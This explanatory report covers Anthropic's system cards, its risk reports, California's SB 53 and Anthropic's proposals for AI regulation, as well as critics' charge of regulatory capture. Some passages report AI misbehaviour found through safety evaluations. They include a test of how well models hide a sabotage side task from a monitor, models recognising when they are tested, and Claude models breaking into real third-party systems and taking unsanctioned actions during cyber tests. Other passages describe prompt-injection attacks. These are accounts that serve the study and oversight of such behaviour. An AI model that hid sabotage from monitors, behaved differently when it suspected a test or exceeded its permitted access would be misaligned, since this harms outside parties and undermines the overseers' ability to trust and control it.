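# Anthropic's system cards and its push for legally required AI transparency

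## What Anthropic's system cards report and what they leave out

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. People use Claude models to write, answer questions and program, and increasingly as agents that carry out long computer tasks by themselves.

The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a public report on the new model's abilities and limits, the company's safety tests and the safeguards it added. Much of the card applies Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and reducing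 catastrophic risk. In the RSP, Anthropic sets thresholds of dangerous ability and commits to testing its models against them and publishing the findings. The RSP also calls for risk reports, which cover all of Anthropic's models together and come out every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Since 2025, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to require this kind of disclosure, and California's SB 53 already requires some of it.

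### How the cards grew

The practice began voluntarily. Anthropic promised to publish a "model card" with every future release in *Model reporting and information sharing*, a statement from the time of Claude 2 (2023). It kept that name for the *Claude 3 model card* in 2024, later added an addendum to that card for Claude 3.5, and had switched to "system card" by Claude 3.7.

The cards then grew longer. In *System Card*, the programmer Simon Willison put the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 had about 150 pages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense, but its *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated April 7, had about 245 pages by the count of an unofficial wiki, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The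 longest card so far, from June 2026, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is shorter, with a table of contents that ends at page 210.

Some of the information in the system cards could only have come from Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted a passage in the June card where Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping people build rival frontier models, for instance with the infrastructure for training them. Users could not see this restriction, so without the card, a programmer who got a poor answer would have had no reason to suspect it.

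### Inside the autumn 2026 cards

Anthropic published its newest card on November 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are two names for one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card is organized much like the September card for version 5.1. The longest part of the September card is the alignment assessment, at 49 pages. Capability tests take up 40 pages, the RSP evaluations 31, model welfare 27, and the account of the training data and training process one.

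The capability part is the closest to marketing. It gives benchmark scores for programming, mathematics, science and office work, alongside scores for other companies' models. Anthropic takes most of the other companies' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards.

In the RSP part, Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats its recent large models as having reached CB-1 and adds filters and access controls accordingly. The open question is whether a model has reached CB-2, and one of the relevant tests is an exercise for human teams. For version 5.1, five teams of PhD-level biologists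 and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to devise a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had only general microbiologists, so a strong result from the generalists would suggest that the model was supplying the missing expertise. Independent graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the teams with plant pathologists on every measure.

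The figures for version 5.2 are higher again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's figures. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the slightly older Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision. This is a serious weakness in a system of thresholds, because Anthropic publishes the numbers but still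 relies on its own judgment to decide whether they meet the threshold.

The card's misuse tests are in three parts, which cover cybersecurity, harmful requests in conversation, and agents. In one test, Anthropic gave its models, working as programming agents, 61 requests that break its rules, such as requests to write malware, and ran each ten times. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub summaries that Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of them and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious agent requests least often and helped with legitimate security work most often. Defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, have improved a great deal. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker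 with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against the small model Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5.

The alignment assessment examines what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm, including whether it lies to users, ignores limits or works around oversight. Its most troubling result comes from a test of whether models can conceal harmful work. Anthropic gives a model an ordinary job plus a side task that would do damage, for instance adding a secret entry point to a company's software, and an automated monitor tries to catch the model doing it. When the monitor could read the reasoning that the model writes out before acting, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never got away with the side task. With the reasoning hidden, Anthropic reports success rates of 6% for Haiku 5.5 and 49% for Opus 5.5 on one version of the test. Because the models were instructed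 to do the side task, these rates measure their ability to conceal it, not their inclination. The results do show that monitoring depends heavily on readable and honest reasoning. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling what appears in that reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The part on model welfare covers the possibility that Claude has its own interests. Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances, offers it choices between tasks and counts signs of distress during training. The concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was that its positive answers might only reflect its training, which is also the obvious objection to the method.

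Anthropic does not base its decision to release a model on any single test. For version 5.1, it weighed the thresholds, the safeguards and its latest risk report, and released the model in two forms with different restrictions. In the risk report, published in August, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because of incidents that became known over the summer. In the system card, Anthropic keeps the new estimate and states that it ran most of the evaluations itself.

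### Comparison with other companies' cards

Anthropic's system cards disclose a lot by industry standards. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and Mowshowitz compared the two companies' documents in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Google's was a brief overview of tests, many of them without results, while Anthropic's was 150 pages long, including the capability assessments. Anthropic's card also mentioned tests in several places without reporting the results.

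In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those for GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked whether an outsider could trace how a measured behavior led to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and the remaining risk. Samadi argues that when some of these links are missing, a card may be candid and detailed but still give the reader only a summary of the company's judgment. The CB-2 decision is a good example, and it appears in a card far longer than Google's.

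### What outside readers found missing

The widest gap concerns training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists 100 facts about a model and its developer and gives a company a point for each one it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, the first 17 facts concern training data. Anthropic earned points for only three of them and called most of the others proprietary. One point was for explaining how it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites as evidence a passage in the Claude 4 card that lists broad kinds of source: public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who consented, and data Anthropic generated itself.

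The newer cards are no more specific about training. In September 2026 Anthropic again described "a proprietary mix" of public and private data, without naming a dataset or giving any quantity of data or computation, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the November card. Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold these details, since they would help its rivals. But withholding them makes benchmark scores harder to check, because a model may do well on a test whose questions it has already seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 opens by correcting a mistake about training on test data. The company had first stated that, for the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, it trained only on the public training set, when it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores are still valid because they came from a separate set that it had not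 used in training, but people outside the company probably could not have caught the mistake.

A subtler omission in the alignment assessment concerns models' awareness of being tested. Models increasingly recognize tests, and good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often this happens. A second AI model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), credits the company with measuring this at all but says the card gives little or no estimate of how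 the awareness changed the model's behavior, in size or even direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the other 40-odd pages of alignment results.

The sharpest dispute over the November card is about automated research. One RSP threshold concerns AI that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research. In the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it thought neither model had crossed this threshold because the models could not replace its researchers and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Days before the 5.2 card appeared, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three times. Anthropic again found that the threshold had not been crossed, a finding Mowshowitz rejects. METR's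 estimate is too uncertain to show that Anthropic is wrong, but it does mean that the answer depends on how the speedup is measured, and Anthropic chooses the measure while also wanting to release the model.

### The risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a different kind of document from a system card. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including one used only internally, and consists mainly of a chain of numbered claims leading to the conclusion that the risk from misaligned models is low. It also has a section on how the argument could fail: the models might be better at covert action, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

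Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, read all 186 pages of the company's report and was somewhat reassured, mainly because Anthropic had volunteered so many embarrassing facts. Its lapses included letting agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and exposing the models' written reasoning to grading during training. The second lapse matters for the concealment test because a model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz's favorable verdict assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

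A company can also leave things out because it does not know them, as the summer's incidents showed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real third-party systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the three cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and that the missing batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on August 4, in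 which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) eleven weeks later.

METR published its own review of the risk report's misalignment section on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, which will be less reassuring as models become more capable, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence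 suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have come away with too favorable a view of the monitoring.

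## What Anthropic wants the law to require, and its reasons

Anthropic's detailed case for compulsory disclosure dates from the summer of 2025, when Republicans in Congress were pushing for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a June op-ed for The New York Times. Quartz quotes him as calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wanted Congress and the White House to write a national transparency standard instead. A ban without one would stop states from acting and leave no national rules in place of theirs.

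### The July 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 7, 2025) set out a draft transparency standard that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. It would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested identifying them by a mix of computing power, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and it invited start-ups to comment on these figures.

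A company above the threshold would have to write a safety framework, which Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework. The framework would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models that act on their own against their developers' intentions. The company would publish the framework on its website, with sensitive information redacted, and certify its own compliance. It would also publish a system card when it deployed a model and update the card after any substantial revision. The law would prohibit the company from lying about its compliance with the framework.

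The ban on lying is short but important. Whistleblower laws generally protect employees who report a violation of law, and breaking a promise in a voluntary policy may not be one. If false statements about compliance are illegal, those laws protect employees who expose them. The ban is also manageable for prosecutors, who need to show only that a company did not do what it said it did, without judging whether its model was safe. Its weakness is that a company can comply by promising little, since Anthropic proposed no minimum level of safety. Anthropic also proposed no outside check on the company's certificate.

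### What SB 53 requires

California enacted much of this on September 29, 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, and Senator Scott Wiener built its successor, SB 53, around disclosure. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

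A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. The act sets no standard for how well a company does any of this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

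The act's equivalent of a system card is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. For models in internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency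 Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer system and injures nobody usually doesn't count. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes hacks that soon fell into this gap.

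The act also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

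Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on September 5, lists legislators' concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, through regulation, which developers the act covers.

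Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after those amendments. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations" but did not want to wait for one. It asked for three improvements. It considered the computation threshold an acceptable start but thought it might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. That last power resembles the one legislators had taken away from the attorney general, but Anthropic did not ask them to restore the audits.

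In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. The state can penalize a company for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with the act, so a breach of the voluntary policy alone would probably bring no penalty. A materially false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal, whichever document it appeared in.

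### Why disclosure should be compulsory

Anthropic's main argument is that competition discourages transparency. A developer that publishes its models' dangerous abilities and its own lapses gives customers and critics reasons to favor a rival that publishes less. It also pays for tests that the rival can skip. A company may accept these disadvantages for a while, but the temptation to cut back grows as models become more powerful and valuable. In its endorsement, Anthropic warned of "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A law binds rivals too, so a company doesn't fall behind by making the required disclosures.

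The argument implies that Anthropic, too, might retreat under enough pressure, so it does not depend on trusting the company. Someone who suspects Anthropic's motives has even more reason to want the law to require its disclosures.

Anthropic wants the law to require disclosure instead of setting safety standards directly. In July 2025 it argued that test methods go out of date within months, so fixed government standards would be counterproductive. Its later system cards support this by reporting that models have increasingly learned to recognize the alignment tests. If a legislature had written the alignment tests of 2025 into law, it would now be relying on weaker evidence than it intended. A duty to publish the best current tests would not need rewriting each time the tests change.

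Disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence when they disagree about how serious the risks are. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts early and leave society exposed if it waits. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, but so far it has done so imperfectly. The act defines an incident so narrowly that Anthropic apparently did not have to report the break-ins by Claude models, which it disclosed voluntarily.

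SB 53 can stop a company from ending disclosure, but not from disclosing much less. The act requires summaries, and Anthropic could probably comply with a few pages where it now publishes more than 200. The more detailed reporting Anthropic has requested would narrow this gap. The competitive pressure to withdraw disclosures was also a prediction, and neither the July proposal nor the endorsement names a company that had already done so.

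### From disclosure to the power to block

By June 2026 Anthropic had changed its position. It still supported the state laws, which by October included acts in New York and Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that because of the pace of progress "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that transparency laws had not been enough but had felt like the most that was possible, partly because few policymakers wanted to act and partly because good rules were hard to design before AI's effects were visible. The 2025 documents defended light rules on the merits, but Amodei's account suggests that political limits had also shaped what Anthropic asked for.

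The full proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would require a risk report on them at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026). The report would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Anthropic also proposed that a reader of the public version should reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all of the company's information. Anthropic's own August 2026 report is borderline by this standard, because METR accepted the conclusion but thought less of the monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public version.

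Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's main claims. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. As one remedy, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

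Anthropic is less definite about the power to block models and offers lawmakers a range of options. They could let a government agency act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. They could also start with lighter measures. A government that chose the mildest options would have much less power to stop dangerous models than the headline proposal suggests.

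| | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Largest developers; example lines of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Models above 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
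| System card trigger | Deployment or substantial revision | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | General-access release of a model with materially greater dangerous abilities or materially weaker safeguards |
| Outside checks | None; the company certifies itself | None required; the company reports how far it used outside evaluators | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
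| Penalties | Lying about compliance is illegal; no amounts given | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue; options for blocking models |

The June text is stricter than SB 53 on some points but looser on new models. SB 53 requires a report for any new frontier model, while the June text requires no system card for a new model that is neither more dangerous nor less protected than its predecessors. Such a model would appear only in the next risk report.

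Anthropic also became more protective of state law. In 2025 it had repeatedly called for a single federal standard for consistency. In June 2026 it opposed letting federal law override state law (preemption) unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic said, Congress should displace state rules only for the functions it had expressly taken over.

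Amodei went further in November, a month after the text of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block internal training as well as commercial releases. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build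 the next. Finally, the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

These proposals would cover a company's internal use of a model before release, which SB 53 barely regulates. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a model reaches customers, but the company may have used the model for months by then, including to develop its successor. Otherwise, the reasoning carries over from 2025. Amodei argues that no one should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because even one that fails to do so could put the public at risk. Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Amodei called the delay very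 substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a rule for every company would remove the disadvantage of delaying alone. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

### Which models the rules would catch

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. This is awkward for SB 53, which uses that figure as its threshold for frontier models.

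SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that Kaplan's figure includes these later stages. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem not to be frontier models under the act. Nobody outside the company can say which ones, because the system cards give no computation totals. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several versions of Opus fall below the threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it. The act also adds the computation used to modify an older model to the computation that produced it, so a series of updates could eventually bring a model over the threshold.

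Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold and earns enough revenue. It must keep its compliance framework, but the act requires a transparency report only for frontier models, and it encourages but does not require Anthropic to report incidents involving other models. The whistleblower provisions are broader, since they cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models of any size.

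Anthropic seems to have published system cards that SB 53 did not require for most of its 2026 models. In December 2025 it had written that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but SB 53 does not prevent Anthropic from quietly abandoning them for these models. Anthropic had warned that the law's compute threshold might miss powerful models, and the threshold it proposed in June 2026 is ten times lower. Even the lower threshold may miss some of these models, since many used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's post as quoted by backslashN. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the act's definitions, but the legislature will decide.

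The release of Claude Mythos Preview to only selected cyber-defense partners shows a gap in Anthropic's own text. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who search their software for weaknesses are using the model for their own purposes. If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic probably owed a transparency report as soon as the partners had access.

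Under the June 2026 text, Anthropic would not have had to publish a system card for Mythos Preview, because the detailed provision applies only to models deployed "for general access". The model would have appeared in the next risk report, up to six months later. This may be a drafting error, since Anthropic calls for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model in the introduction to the same part. The result is still strange, because Anthropic's announcement of the framework cites the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found as evidence that governments must act. Anthropic did publish a full card for the model.

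The gap could also let a later public release go without a card. A general-access model needs a card only if it is materially more capable, in one of the covered risk areas, than any model the company has "previously deployed", or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable model. If giving partners access counts as deployment, a company could give partners a powerful model without a card, then sell an equally capable model to the public with strong safeguards, again without a card. Replacing "for general access" with SB 53's definition of deployment would solve both problems.

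## The charge that the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors

Anthropic's proposals have always exempted small companies, but some of its loudest critics say the proposals would drive small companies out of the market. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. In the classic form, an industry gains control of its regulator. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years of supervising American airlines.

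The United States has no such agency for AI, and Anthropic's critics mostly argue instead that the cost of complying with rules favors large companies. Much of that cost is fixed. A company needs lawyers, tests and reports even if it has few customers, and a large company can spread the expense over far more sales. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* says mandatory safety audits "scale beautifully for incumbents and crush everyone else". A company that already does what the law requires has a further advantage, because it pays little more while its rivals have to start paying. Anthropic had been publishing its system cards for two years when it asked for a law to require them.

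### Sacks's accusation and the first replies

Critics have made this charge since Anthropic's campaign began. When Amodei argued against the ban on state AI laws in June 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason replied with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI, made the charge in response to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy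 Based on Fear-Mongering*. Within a week he added that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* finds little evidence that the company caused them, and notes that OpenAI and Meta also spoke well of SB 53 after it passed. Anthropic did not endorse SB 53 until the bill's last weeks, but it had some influence on the text. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended the company by pointing to the bill's exemption for companies with lower revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

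Amodei also argued that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by damaging them. Clark had similarly said that work with start-ups had shaped the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't address the few that train competing models, which are the ones a regulatory capture strategy would target.

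Sacks's accusation appeared in a draft executive order that leaked in November 2025, which called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows that both passages had been removed by the time Trump signed the order on December 11. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. It keeps the argument that 50 different sets of rules are hard on start-ups. The order could still be used against SB 53, because it tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosure unconstitutionally and asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that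 would override conflicting state laws.

### "A DMV for AI"

The dispute resumed in August 2026 on the podcast All-In, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post as AI czar, then repeated the capture charge. Sacks warned that any regulatory agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China imposed no such constraint.

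That objection does not apply to SB 53, which has no approval step. It is stronger against what Anthropic has asked for since. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei said in July that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt. If the testers were slow, developers would have to wait to release their models.

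Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor their smaller competitors, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the cost of computing. He said that whether a rule leads to regulatory capture depends on what is in it.

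Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. He admits that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argues that the public is better off with food safety rules than without. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less relevant to frontier AI because opening a restaurant costs far less than developing a frontier model. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is a closer comparison. A few manufacturers dominate it, but he does not think safety rules are the main reason.

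### Who should design the rules

Some critics who want much stricter regulation than Sacks also distrust Anthropic's part in writing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that good intentions bend toward commercial interests and that Amodei's plans for slowing AI development amount to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, makes a similar objection to the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October.

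Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each AI company. In September Amodei asked companies to commit to this and cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission use the powers it already has.

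Exempting small companies does not answer this objection, which would apply even if the rules bound only Anthropic. Amodei's November proposals answer part of it, since they would put the evaluators into law and add government testing, but the problem of pay remains. Karpf is also right that companies shape the details. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a committee added a revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" and set it at $100 million, the figure Anthropic had suggested in its July 2025 proposal. In this case, though, Anthropic's influence helped smaller firms, and other groups also tried to shape the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

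### Who would have to comply, and at what cost

The thresholds are the best evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. A start-up that builds on another company's model has no duties under SB 53. One that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold must provide a basic report on the model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It must also give notice of serious incidents. Such a company is unlikely to be small, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programs for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

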